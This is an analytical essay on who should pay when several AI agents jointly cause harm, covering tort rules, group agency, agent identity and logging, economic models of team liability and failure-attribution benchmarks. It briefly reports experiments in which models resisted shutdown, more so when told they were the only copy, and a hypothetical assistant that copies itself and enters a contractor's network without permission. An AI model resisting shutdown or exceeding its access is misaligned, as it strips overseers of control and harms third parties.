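American product liability has rules for products assembled from other companies' components, but they assume the assembler selected the parts beforehand, and A's developer never selected B or C. An employer's liability depends on someone having authorised the agent's actions, and here the chain of authority passes through software that belongs to other companies. The victim could sue all three companies as joint wrongdoers, but would need a record of what passed between the agents, and most systems don't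 keep one. California's AB 316 also doesn't settle which of them should pay.

The problem is worse on platforms where thousands of agents talk to one another. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an agent there may pick up a harmful strategy from the others, in which case no single person's choices explain the harm.

Still, someone let A choose its own helpers. Gabison and Xian argue that a person who picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection, and that once the agent starts picking others, the claim is more likely to be negligent supervision. A's operator could have restricted A to a list of approved agents or capped the requests made on A's behalf. The case is harder if the operator did both and the approved agents still interacted badly.

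### Four candidates

Srinivasan suggests that legislators might presume that the developer of the directing agent, here A, bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. (The post's other options are joint and several liability and proportional fault.) The developer wrote the method A uses to choose its helpers, and the victim can usually identify A. A presumption would also give the developer a reason to build in good records, which it would need to escape liability. Srinivasan doesn't specify what would rebut the presumption. Proof that A told B and C to send at most 3 requests each, and that both ignored this, might be enough. The presumption can't help when agents from three unrelated companies overload the same service, because no agent directs the others.

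The second candidate is the deployer. English law recognises a few non-delegable duties, which an organisation can't discharge by handing the work to someone else. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the UKJT's example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can claim contribution from the developer afterwards. Mishcon de Reya add that the trust would probably be liable even if its decision to use the tool wasn't negligent. Employers have a similar duty to provide a safe system of work, so the factory worker could probably claim from the employer without showing which planner moved the arm.

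These duties are rare and typically protect people in someone's care, such as patients, pupils and prisoners. Customers of the online service are unlikely to owe one to the company that runs it. It is also unclear whether someone must have been careless. In the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the duty covers negligence by whoever took over the work. An AI system can't be negligent in law, so a claimant might have to show that its developer was negligent.

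Legislation can create broader duties. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Indian data protection law makes the deployer responsible for all the personal data its agents process. In the example of the leaked customer records, a company that deployed both agents would therefore have to answer for the leak.

The developer of the underlying model is the third candidate. Gabison and Xian set out the argument that it can avoid accidents most cheaply, because users often can't detect a defect and couldn't repair it if they did. If A, B and C all run on the same model, its developer may be the only party able to change all three. But the developer can't anticipate every use. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the UKJT thinks developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. However,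 Pinsent Masons report that the UKJT thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

Finally, a statute can name the party who is liable. The international conventions on nuclear liability, signed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, make a nuclear plant's operator liable for an accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Victims can't sue the supplier. The operator must carry insurance or another form of security, and its liability is often capped. Victims know whom to sue, and only one party needs cover for the full risk.

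The rule is easy to apply to nuclear plants because they have licensed operators and fixed sites. For AI agents, a statute would have to define the responsible party, perhaps as the operator of the agent that accepted the customer's request. In the market report example, A's operator would then owe the full 120. In the original example, three operators would again fit that definition.

The table compares what the candidates can usually observe and control.

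| Candidate | Can usually observe | Can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the directing agent | How the agent chooses helpers, but often not what happens in a customer's run | Selection method, default limits, record-keeping |
| Deployer | Its own instructions and results, but perhaps not which other agents took part | Tools, budget, approved agents, whether to use AI at all |
| Model developer | Test results and some use of its model, but rarely other companies' systems | The model's behaviour for every customer |
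| Party named by statute | Depends on who it is | Depends on who it is |

Only the service, which was the victim, was sure to see all 16 requests.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) starts from a similar principle, that responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk, but divides responsibility among several parties. It holds the company that provides an agent responsible for actions beyond the agent's permissions and for missing logs, the platform the agent uses responsible for careless security, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions. This matches responsibility to control, but the victim again has to find out what went wrong before knowing whom to sue.

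### When the group counts as one agent

Another possibility is to hold the group itself responsible, as the law does with a corporation. The philosopher Christian List, who developed a theory of group agency with Philip Pettit, gives three conditions for agency in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*. A system must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A well-organised company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square doesn't.

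By this standard, when A, B and C work for unrelated customers, they are like the crowd, because they share neither a goal nor an understanding of how busy the service is. When A directs B and C to work on one market report, the three come closer to being a group agent.

Corporate liability fills what List (2021), in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, calls responsibility gaps. A company can owe compensation even when no employee, manager or director is personally liable, and some countries also allow criminal liability. Applying this to a group of AI agents wouldn't require believing they are conscious. List discusses consciousness as a possible reason to give AI systems a stronger moral status, a prospect he calls very hypothetical.

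Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a more precise test, which looks only at behaviour. They start with a single agent. Let c be its context, which includes how everyone else behaves and how the environment works, and let U be a measure of how well some goal is met. In their main version, something acts as an agent with goal U if, in every context, its policy s satisfies

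s ∈ arg max E[ U | s′, c ],

where the maximum is over all policies s′ it could have adopted. In other words, it always does as well as it can by that goal. If U were constant, every policy would pass, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour also differs between at least two contexts.

Several agents count as one if we can replace them with a single agent in a simpler causal model that still predicts correctly what happens, including after an intervention. One example is a learning system with two parts. The critic predicts the reward for each action and tries to make its predictions accurate. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose going left pays 1 and going right pays 3. Once the critic has learned this, the actor goes right. If we raise the reward for going left to 5, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches. A model with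 one reward-seeking agent predicts this switch, even though neither part aims at the actual reward.

An investigator could test A, B and C in a similar way by switching B off. If A then passes its work to C and the report still gets finished, a model that treats the three as one agent that wants the report fits well. If the three are working for unrelated customers, nobody takes over B's work.

Passing such a test isn't enough to justify liability, though. People might see a market as a collective agent even though its buyers and sellers want different things, as Jørgensen and colleagues mention, but nobody would hold the market itself liable for an outage.

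### A group with nothing to lose

List points out that a court can take a corporation's assets, and asks what the equivalent would be for AI. A group of agents that owns nothing can't compensate anyone, and a fine gives it no reason to behave differently. Kolt (2026) argues more generally that incentives and enforcement may not work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

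In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. An action counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the company's digital credentials. If it does, the A-corp can't argue that the agent acted without authority. Since agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, Arbel and colleagues expect those running an A-corp to avoid harms for which it would have to pay damages.

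If A, B and C belonged to one A-corp, nobody outside it would have to divide the 120 among them. But if each belonged to a different A-corp, a court would have to divide the loss among the three companies, just as it would among three operators.

The proposal also depends on how much money the A-corp has. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so if an A-corp with assets of 20 caused the outage, its owner would lose at most that stake and the service would not recover the other 100. A court could make the owner pay more if the company had too little capital from the start or the owner had been negligent. Compulsory insurance would be more reliable, and *Delegation Rights* suggests insurance or a bond for providers of high-risk agents.

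People could use AI-run companies to avoid responsibility. Argentina's government has proposed a law that would allow such companies, and experts consulted by the news agency EFE warned of a "laboratory of artificial impunity", as ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reports. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that even the bill's most autonomous type of company needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The promoter's liability may not cover an accident a year later.

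### Which agent was it?

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying an agent. Thin identity connects an agent's action to the human or company behind it. Thick identity identifies the agent itself, as something that persists over time and has stable goals.

They imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

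Even counting the agents in this story is hard. The copies began identical but then did different tasks. Agents from different companies worked together, so sorting them by model would split up a team. An agent can also persist while its developer replaces its model, instructions and memory one at a time. Investigators can observe what agents do, but two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

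Thin identity makes much of this unnecessary for compensation. When the Shapley value divided the outage's cost by agent, A's operator could cut its share from 80 to 60 by running two agents instead of one. If the court groups agents by operator before it divides the cost, that share stays at 80 however many agents the operator runs. An operator could still lower its share by setting up two companies, so the court would need to know who owns them.

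Arbel and colleagues think that thin identity isn't enough, because owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. They want the law to deter agents directly, which means penalising the right one. They compare agents to twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always punished for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If both care only that one of them succeeds, a court has to punish both.

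Shutting down one copy of an agent may likewise achieve nothing if the other copies pursue the same goal. There is some evidence that models respond to whether other copies exist. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that they were the only copy and would never run again.

The A-corp is meant to let thick identity emerge without anyone counting agents. An agent that controls the company's money will be careful to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and companies that choose badly will run out of money. This is plausible for capable agents that plan far ahead. But an A-corp that runs out of money may leave victims unpaid, and the mechanism works only if agents respond to financial loss much as firms do. For compensation alone, it seems simpler to identify the owner and require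 insurance.

### What the records would have to show

Even thin identity needs records that most systems lack. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry at every handoff between agents, stating which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify, because a log is useless if nobody can tell who was behind an entry.

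Developers already have many of the tools. Arbel and colleagues describe digital keys and tokens like those companies use to give employees different levels of access. A directing agent might give one helper a token to view settings and another a token to spend up to $100. Each token carries a signature, so an investigator can trace it to the main key and then to the owner.

The table shows what a court would need to know about B in the market report example.

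| Question | What the record should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Verified identity of the agent, its developer and its operator | B, which company Y built and runs |
| On whose authority? | A signed permission that leads back to a person or company | Token from A, under A's operator's key |
| What was it told to do? | Instructions, data received and limits | Find sales figures; send at most 3 requests |
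| What did it do? | Actions and outputs, with times | 5 requests at 10:02 |
| How close was the shared limit? | Running total from the service | Rose from 6 to 11; limit 10 |

A log of handoffs alone would miss the last row, because the agents send their requests to the service rather than to one another. The service also has to keep records when the constraint is shared.

Tokens can also prevent some joint violations. If B's token allows only 3 requests and the service rejects the fourth, B can't exceed its allotment. But a valid token doesn't prove that the agents' combined actions are safe. In the customer records example, each agent could stay within its permissions while the pair leaked the records.

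Srinivasan notes that the US standards agency NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026, and that shared formats for logging what agents do already exist. No law requires companies to use these formats across a whole chain of agents. A proposed US law, the AI AGENT Act, would have NIST identify standards for authenticating agents to online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

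### An owner in name only

Better records make it easier to find a human to blame, but that person may have had little control. In the story of the slow connection, the user tapped "Yes" and declined to read the technical details. Arbel and colleagues argue that if an owner couldn't practicably have prevented the harm, holding the owner liable does nothing to deter it and may seem unfair. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of an instinct to look for a human scapegoat. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that people and agents often treat an agent's owner as responsible, but that agents don't reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner.

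Putting a human in charge of approvals may not help much. An employee who has to approve 2,000 handoffs in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Professionals may not be free to refuse the technology, since the UKJT warns that they could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that legal duties then stay with a person who can oversee only a limited amount of work. It proposes that a registered person set limits in advance and decide only the cases that the agents refer to them. That makes the person's job manageable, though someone still has to decide which cases the agents should refer.

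The risk of scapegoating is smaller when the named party is an insured company and the law requires it to pay without a finding of fault. The company can include the cost of insurance in its prices and claim contribution from the other parties. An employee who loses a professional licence over a decision made by three companies' agents can't pass that loss on to anyone.

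## Which rules give every agent a reason to take care?

A rule about who pays after an accident also affects what people do beforehand. An operator that expects to pay for a collision has a reason to buy a better sensor. Economists compare liability rules by working out how much care each party would take if it only wanted to keep its own costs down.

Suppose two operators, X and Y, run robots in the same warehouse, and each can spend 30 on a precaution. A collision would cause harm of 100, and its probability depends on how many of the operators take the precaution.

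| Who takes care | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Spending on care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| One | 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Both | 0.1 | 10 | 60 | 70 |

Each precaution costs 30 and lowers the expected harm by 40, so the total cost is lowest when both operators take care. The next table shows what X can expect to pay under five rules, including the cost of any precaution. In each pair, the first number applies if X is careless and the second if X is careful.

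| Rule | If Y is careless | If Y is careful | Who takes care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, whatever they did | 45, 55 | 25, 35 | Neither |
| Each pays the full 100 | 90, 80 | 50, 40 | Both |
| Only careless operators pay, jointly and severally | 45, 30 | 50, 30 | Both |
| Only careless operators pay, at most half each | 45, 30 | 25, 30 | One of them |
| Jointly and severally, but X has only 50 to lose | 45, 30 | 25, 30 | Only Y |

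### Why splitting the bill fails

Under an equal split, X's precaution saves 40 in expected harm, but half of that saving goes to Y. X won't spend 30 to save 20, and neither will Y. This is moral hazard, the economists' term for people taking too little care when others bear part of the cost and can't observe what they do.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that the problem affects any team that divides exactly what it produces. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the theorem. Each member i chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs it vᵢ(aᵢ). Nobody can observe the efforts, only the team's output x, and member i receives a share sᵢ(x). At the efficient level of effort, a little more effort adds as much to output as it costs:

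∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

But a member who looks only at its own pay stops where

sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both equations hold only if sᵢ′ is 1, which means the member's pay rises by the full value of any extra output. This would have to be true of every member at once, which is impossible if the shares add up to x.

Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only sharing rules that change smoothly with output. The full proof considers a small shortfall that any one of the n members could have caused by working less. Since nobody knows who did, each member's pay must fall by at least the effort that member would have saved by causing it. Near the efficient point, that saving is almost as large as the shortfall. Total pay must therefore fall by about n times the shortfall. But if pay always adds up to output, it can fall only by the shortfall.

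In the warehouse, an operator that pays p after a collision saves 0.4p by taking care. The precaution costs 30, so p must be at least 75 to make it worthwhile. A court with only 100 to divide can therefore make one operator careful, but not both. An equal split would be enough if the precaution cost less than 20. If operators can vary their care by small amounts, however, some further care is always worth its cost to the group but not to the operator paying for it.

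X and Y could solve the problem themselves with a binding agreement. If both take care under an equal split, each expects to pay 35 instead of 45. But each would need a way to check what the other did.

### Charging everyone for the whole harm

Holmstrom's remedy lets the payments add up to something other than the value of the team's total output. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed sum that more than compensates for its effort if the team reaches the efficient output. If output falls even slightly short, nobody gets anything. A member that slacks off loses its whole payment, and an outsider keeps what the team produced.

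The second rule in the table does the same for harm. When each operator pays the full 100, care saves it 40 and costs it 30. But the two payments come to 200, and the victim has lost only 100. A victim that received the full 200 would be better off after a collision, so the extra money has to go to an outsider, such as the state. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that an outsider who profits from failure may try to cause it.

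This arrangement is vulnerable to collusion. After a collision, X and Y could offer the victim 110 to keep quiet. The victim would gain 10, and the operators would together save 90. If the operators expect to do this, each expects to pay only 55 after a collision. Taking care then saves each operator only 22, so both stop doing it.

If X and Y make their decisions together, or have the same owner, the rule makes them too careful. A collision costs them 200 in total, so they would spend up to 80 on a precaution that prevents only 40 of expected harm. A single owner should pay only 100. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the parties act separately.

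Large penalties can also drive out useful businesses. When both operators are careful, each expects to pay 40 in total, so together they pay 80 for an activity that costs society 70. If the work is worth 38 to each of them, its combined value of 76 exceeds the cost to society, but both would leave because each would pay more than the work is worth to it. Giving each operator a fixed payment of 5, whatever happens, would keep them in business without weakening their incentives to take care.

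### A tax on a total that anyone can measure

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1988, applies Holmstrom's idea to pollution from farms. An authority can measure the pollution in a river (the ambient level) but can't tell how much came from each farm. If x is the measured level and x̄ is the target, farm i pays

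tᵢ(x − x̄) + kᵢ  if x is above x̄, and  tᵢ(x − x̄)  otherwise.

The rate tᵢ applies to the whole group's excess, and kᵢ is a fixed penalty for missing the target. When pollution is below the target, the farm receives a subsidy instead of paying. The authority can use either part alone or both.

Suppose the online service slows down instead of failing, and each request above 10 costs it 20. With a tax rate of 20 and no fixed penalty, the operators of A, B and C each pay 120 for the 6 excess requests. Together they pay 360 for a harm of 120, but an operator whose agent sends one request fewer saves 20, which is exactly the harm prevented. The service only has to count the total number of requests. Training with equal penalty shares works the same way, since each unit of the team's cost adds the full multiplier to every agent's penalty.

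The right fixed penalty is the cost of a little more care divided by how much that extra care raises the chance of meeting the target. For X and Y, this is 30/0.4 = 75, the same figure as before.

A farm may have to pay because of a storm, or receive a subsidy for a dry season in which it did nothing. A farm that cares only about its average costs still has a reason to take care, because more care lowers its expected payment. Setting the payments correctly is harder. If every unit of pollution does the same damage, the tax rate per unit equals that damage. Otherwise the authority also needs to know what care costs, and to set a fixed penalty it needs to know how each farm affects the chance of meeting the target.

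Segerson also notes that farmers can't refuse the tax but can leave farming. If the group does better than the target, every farm is paid for the whole improvement, so the subsidies can total far more than the improvement is worth. Farms could profit by colluding to cut pollution further than is worthwhile.

### Tests in the laboratory

In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004) tested group penalties on coffee mill managers and students in Costa Rica. In each round, two players each chose how many units of pollution to remove, from 0 to 3. The first unit cost 20, the second 40 and the third 60, while each unit removed was worth 50 to society, so the best outcome was for each player to remove 2.

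Each pair of players received a subsidy of 50 for each unit it removed, and faced a fine of 34 if it removed fewer than 4. Under collective fining, the two players split the subsidy and the fine equally. Under random fining, one player paid the whole fine and the other received the whole subsidy. The expected payoffs were the same in both games, and each pair played at least five rounds of each. The percentages below are calculated from the published round-by-round results for the first five rounds.

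| Group | First game | Best outcome | Second game | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, 16 pairs | Collective fine | 25% | Random fine | 60% |
| Students, 21 pairs | Collective fine | 35% | Random fine | 47% |
| Students, 16 pairs | Random fine | 36% | Collective fine | 59% |

Players did better in their second game, whichever fine it used, so practice seems to have mattered more than the type of fine. In the paper's statistical comparison of the two first games, one student group's counts appear to be an accidental copy of the other's. But the round-by-round results still support the conclusion that the type of fine mattered less, since the groups reached the best outcome in 35% and 36% of rounds.

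The penalties were less effective than the theory predicts, perhaps because the incentive was small. When one player removed 2 units, the other got 74 points for also removing 2 and 72 for removing only 1. There was also a second equilibrium, in which each player removed 1 unit and got 47 points. In the first game, managers met the target at unnecessary cost in about 40% of rounds, compared with 14% for the larger student group, possibly because the managers were too cautious. Some participants complained privately that random fining could punish a firm that had done its part.

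Other experiments suggest that groups respond better than their individual members do. Spraggon (1998) found in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* that some of Segerson's schemes can solve the problem for the group as a whole. Spraggon's dissertation, *Exogenous targeting instruments for eliciting efficiency in groups*, reports that individuals still departed from the equilibrium and attributes this to a preference for equality and to mistakes. It also discusses a 1997 study by Nalbantian and Schotter, who concluded that teams need costly monitoring or competition. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* found that groups whose members differed from one another could reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality.

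Communication can help or harm, depending on the scheme. Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006), in *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance*, found that communication made fixed fines more efficient, probably because players could agree on the better equilibrium. In *Nonpoint source pollution*, a study of an ambient tax divided by the number of firms, firms cut their pollution when they could talk freely, but the scheme worked less well when talking cost them money. Under this tax, as under an equal split of the damages, firms reach the best outcome only if they cooperate.

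In *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality* (2019), Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer tested a penalty capped at the farm subsidy each participant received. Such a cap can remove the incentive to cut pollution when pollution is high. If the service's tax of 20 per excess request were capped at 60, each operator would pay 60 for any total of 13 or more. A could cut its requests from 6 to 3, bringing the total down from 16 to 13, and still pay 60. Participants in the experiment nevertheless came close to the best level of pollution.

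Palm-Forster and colleagues also let participants keep their whole subsidy if they bought a cleaner technology that the authority could verify. This protected careful participants from paying for others' pollution. More participants bought the technology, but total pollution was about the same, and the group was worse off because reducing pollution this way cost more. The authority may still have to offer similar protection. Few governments have tried ambient penalties, and critics doubt that voters would accept a charge on one firm for what its neighbours did.

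### Punishing all but one

Group penalties need an outsider to take the extra money, but Rasmusen shows that a team can do without one if its members dislike risk enough. Suppose the operators of A, B and C together owe 120 for the outage. A random draw could make one of them pay 500 and give the other two 190 each, which Rasmusen calls a scapegoat contract. Or it could make two of them pay 500 each and give the third 880, a "massacre" contract. Either way, the net payment is 120, an average of 40 per operator, as under an equal split.

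An operator that cares only about averages would treat all three arrangements alike. One that dislikes risk would try much harder to avoid the draws, and especially the massacre. Rasmusen proves that if any scheme whose payments add up to the total can induce efficient effort, the massacre can too, because no other scheme exposes members to as much risk. The massacre works if members are risk-averse enough or have enough to lose. A fully insured operator wouldn't face the risk, and a large company might not mind it.

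In Rasmusen's model, output depends only on effort, so a team that does its part never faces the draw. X and Y would face it 10% of the time even if both took care. A team might also cancel the draw once things had gone wrong, since everyone would prefer a fixed payment to the gamble. Rasmusen suggests making the draw immediate and automatic, because the winner won't agree to cancel it once it has taken place.

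A threat to punish a whole group may not be believable. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, study a manager who is unwilling to punish people who weren't really to blame. If a whole team is responsible and fails, the manager can't tell who should have stepped forward and so blames nobody. The members expect this and do nothing. Making one person responsible in advance solves the problem, provided the manager can't blame anyone else. Courts and regulators that dislike punishing innocent operators could face the same problem.

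### Charging only the careless

Under the third rule in the table, an operator avoids liability by taking care. If Y is careful and X is careless, X must pay for all the harm, an expected 50, so X prefers to spend 30 on care. If both are careless, they expect to pay 90 between them. However a court divides the 90, at least one of them pays 45 or more and would rather spend 30 on care, so both end up taking care.

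Landes and Posner's *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980) found that this result does not depend on how careless parties share the damages. Golding's *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty* (1982) proved it for cases where care varies smoothly and the legal standard equals the efficient level. Under these conditions, the division of fault still matters for fairness but does not affect how much care the parties take.

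The result can fail when a careless party pays only its own share. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) considers two firms, Row and Column, that dump waste at one landfill. If only Column is negligent and it pays in proportion to its waste, nobody pays for Row's portion of the damage. Column therefore bears only part of the extra damage it causes. The same happens in the fourth row of the table, where X pays at most half. But if the court based the shares on fault, a careless X would have all of the fault when Y was careful, and would pay the full 100.

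Strict liability, under which the firms pay whether or not they were careless, has a different weakness. Each firm dumps too much because it pays for only part of the damage its extra waste causes. Suppose the damage from the landfill is the square of the total waste. If each firm dumps 3 units, the damage is 36 and each pays 18. If Column dumps a fourth unit, the damage rises by 13 to 49. Column pays four sevenths of that, or 28, so its bill rises by only 10, and Row pays the other 3. The result is the same whether liability is joint or several, as long as both firms can pay.

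*Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) concluded that several of the rules courts use to divide damages are inefficient. One remedy, which Kornhauser and Revesz credit to Miceli and Segerson in a later survey, is to charge each firm for the damage it adds. When the two firms produce 3 units each, the damage is 36. It would be 9 if either firm were absent, so each pays 27. The payments total 54, which again breaks Holmstrom's condition that they add up to the damage.

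A strict but-for test can also undermine a negligence rule. Suppose the probability of a collision is 0.9 unless both operators take care. If both are careless, neither is a but-for cause, because care by one alone would not have reduced the risk. The test therefore excuses both, and neither has a reason to take care alone. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that but-for causation can produce inefficient equilibria of this kind. The outage measured against allotments has the same structure.

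Negligence also requires the court to determine who was careful. Suppose it judges each operator wrongly 20% of the time, and Y is careful. X expects to pay 31.8 if it takes care and 36 if it doesn't, so it takes care. With an error rate of 30%, X expects to pay 32.6 if it takes care and 29.8 if it doesn't, so it stops taking care. Golding shows that courts can usually correct for moderate errors by changing the standard of care. When the parties know more about their own care than the court does, letting careless parties claim contribution from one another can give better results than making whichever one the victim sues bear the whole loss.

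Uncertain proof can be especially hard on a party with little fault. Kornhauser and Revesz give the example of a victim with a $100 claim who has an independent 50% chance of winning against each of two defendants, Row, with 25% of the fault, and Column, with 75%. If the victim wins against only one defendant, that defendant may have to pay the full $100. Row therefore expects to pay $31.25 and Column $43.75, which leaves Row with about 42% of the expected payments.

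### When a party has too little to lose

If X has only 50 to lose, it expects to lose 25 by being careless while Y is careful, so it won't spend 30 on care. Y still takes care, because it would expect to pay 45 otherwise. *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) explains this as the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell described in 1986. A firm with $1 million that could cause $10 million of damage decides how careful to be as if the damage were $1 million.

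Under joint and several negligence, X takes care only if it has more than 60 to lose. If each operator must pay for the full harm regardless of conduct, the threshold rises to 75, because even a careful operator has to pay if there is a collision. Compulsory insurance would protect the victim, but it would make X careful only if the insurer checked X's precautions or charged more for carelessness.

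One party's insolvency can also affect what the other does. Suppose two firms, Row and Column, are both strictly liable. Row has no money and dumps 3 units of waste. Column can also dump 3, for a total damage of 100, or give up 20 in profit to dump only 1, for a total damage of 60.

If liability is several, Column pays 50 when it dumps 3 units and 15 when it dumps 1, so cutting back saves it 35 in damages and is worth the 20 it costs. If liability is joint, Column also has to cover Row's share, so it owes 100 when it dumps 3 units and 60 when it dumps 1. If Column has only 55, it loses everything under joint liability whether or not it cuts back, so it has no reason to cut back. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a domino effect.

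In this example, several liability makes Column cut back if it has more than 35, while joint liability does so only if it has more than 80. With enough money, Column would be more careful under joint liability, because it would face the whole cost of its waste. It would even dump less than if Row were solvent, but the extra caution is worthwhile given how much Row dumps. Which rule is better therefore depends on how much the parties can pay. The domino effect can't occur for X and Y, whose care affects the probability of harm but not its size, and their reason to take care grows with the amount they have to lose.

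### When only one party needs to act

Sometimes a precaution by one party is enough. Suppose harm of 100 is certain unless X or Y prevents it, which would cost X 60 and Y 70. X is the least-cost avoider, and if it knows it will have to pay for the harm, it spends the 60. The legal scholar Dillbary explains that, in Landes and Posner's analysis, a court can create this incentive by holding both parties liable and then letting the other party recover its payment from the least-cost avoider.

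*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows why holding the party with the lower cost of care liable can fail when the parties don't know each other's costs. Suppose the harm would be 100, and either X could prevent it for 60 or Y could for 70. If each thinks it has an even chance of being the cheaper party, each expects to pay at most 50 in liability, so neither takes care and the harm occurs. Each also hopes that the other will act, since one party's care protects both from liability.

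It can therefore be better to choose a responsible party in advance than to choose the right one afterwards. If Y knows that it alone will have to pay, it spends 70, which is 10 more than necessary but 30 less than the harm. Dillbary similarly argues that when all bystanders could help equally well, making the tallest one responsible could be as efficient as any other choice. This supports naming a responsible party by statute, even if that party isn't always the cheapest avoider.

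Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa favour fines for breaking a rule of conduct, whether or not an accident follows. Such a fine gives each party its own reason to act instead of waiting for the other. In the original warehouse game, any fine above 30 for skipping the precaution would be enough if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught one in ten, the fine would have to exceed 300, which a small operator might be unable to pay. When only one party needs to take the precaution, fining everyone who skips it could make both pay for it.

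The table compares the main rules. Amounts of money refer to the original warehouse game.

| Rule | What someone must observe | Do payments equal the harm? | When it induces care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | The harm and who took part | Yes | If care costs less than 20, or the parties can make a binding agreement |
| Each pays the full harm | The harm and who took part | No, they are twice the harm with two parties | If each has more than 75 to lose and they don't hide the harm |
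| Negligence, joint and several | The harm and each party's care | Yes if anyone was careless; otherwise nobody pays | If courts are fairly accurate and each has more than 60 to lose |
| Negligence, shares based on each party's part in the harm | The harm, each party's care and its part in the harm | Not if only some were careless | For only one of the two operators |
| Strict liability, shares based on amount | The harm and each party's amount | Yes, if all can pay | Too weakly if damage rises faster than the total |
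| Charge for the damage each party adds | The harm and what it would have been without each party | No, usually more | If all can pay |
| Least-cost avoider pays | The harm and each party's cost of care | Yes, if that party can pay | If the party knows in advance that it will be liable |
| Ambient tax or fixed penalty | The total; costs and effects of care may be needed to set the rate | Usually not | If all can pay and the group settles on the good equilibrium |
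| Massacre contract | Whether the team fell short | Yes | If members dislike risk enough and have enough to lose |
| Fine for carelessness | Each party's care, even without an accident | No, the fine doesn't depend on the harm | If the fine times the chance of detection exceeds 30 and each can pay it |

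## Do tracing and penalties work on teams of language-model agents?

A rule that holds only careless parties liable works only if someone can find out who was careless, and any penalty works only if whoever bears it behaves differently afterwards. Lawyers and economists developed these rules for people and companies. Researchers have only recently started to test how far either condition holds for teams of language-model agents.

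### Looking for the decisive error

In automated failure attribution, a language-model judge reads the log of a failed run and names the agent responsible and the step at which the run went wrong. The best-known benchmark for this, Who&When (2025), consists of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People designed some of the teams, and a program assembled the others. Human experts read the logs and marked the responsible agent and the step for each failure.

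The experts looked for the decisive error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes this as an error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, if everything before it stayed the same and everything after it could adjust. This is the but-for test, with the added rule that if several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

The simplest methods show the judge the whole log at once, show it one step at a time, or repeatedly halve the log to narrow down the error. *DeFA* (2026) first has the model work out which steps used information from which earlier steps. In one run, a browsing agent fetched a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16 an assistant compared it with another ranking, and the answer at step 19 was that the two lists shared five films, when they actually shared six. The fetched table contained the missing film, so the error was the assistant's comparison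 at step 16.

The table shows each method's accuracy, with GLM-5.2 as the judge for all of them. *Who&When Pro* is a newer benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting a failure. Its figures below come from a sample of 300 text-only runs, 89 of which count towards the accuracy for agents.

| Method | Who&When: agent (%) | Who&When: step (%) | Pro: agent (%) | Pro: step (%) |
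|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| One step at a time | 46.7 | 27.2 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| Halving the log | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
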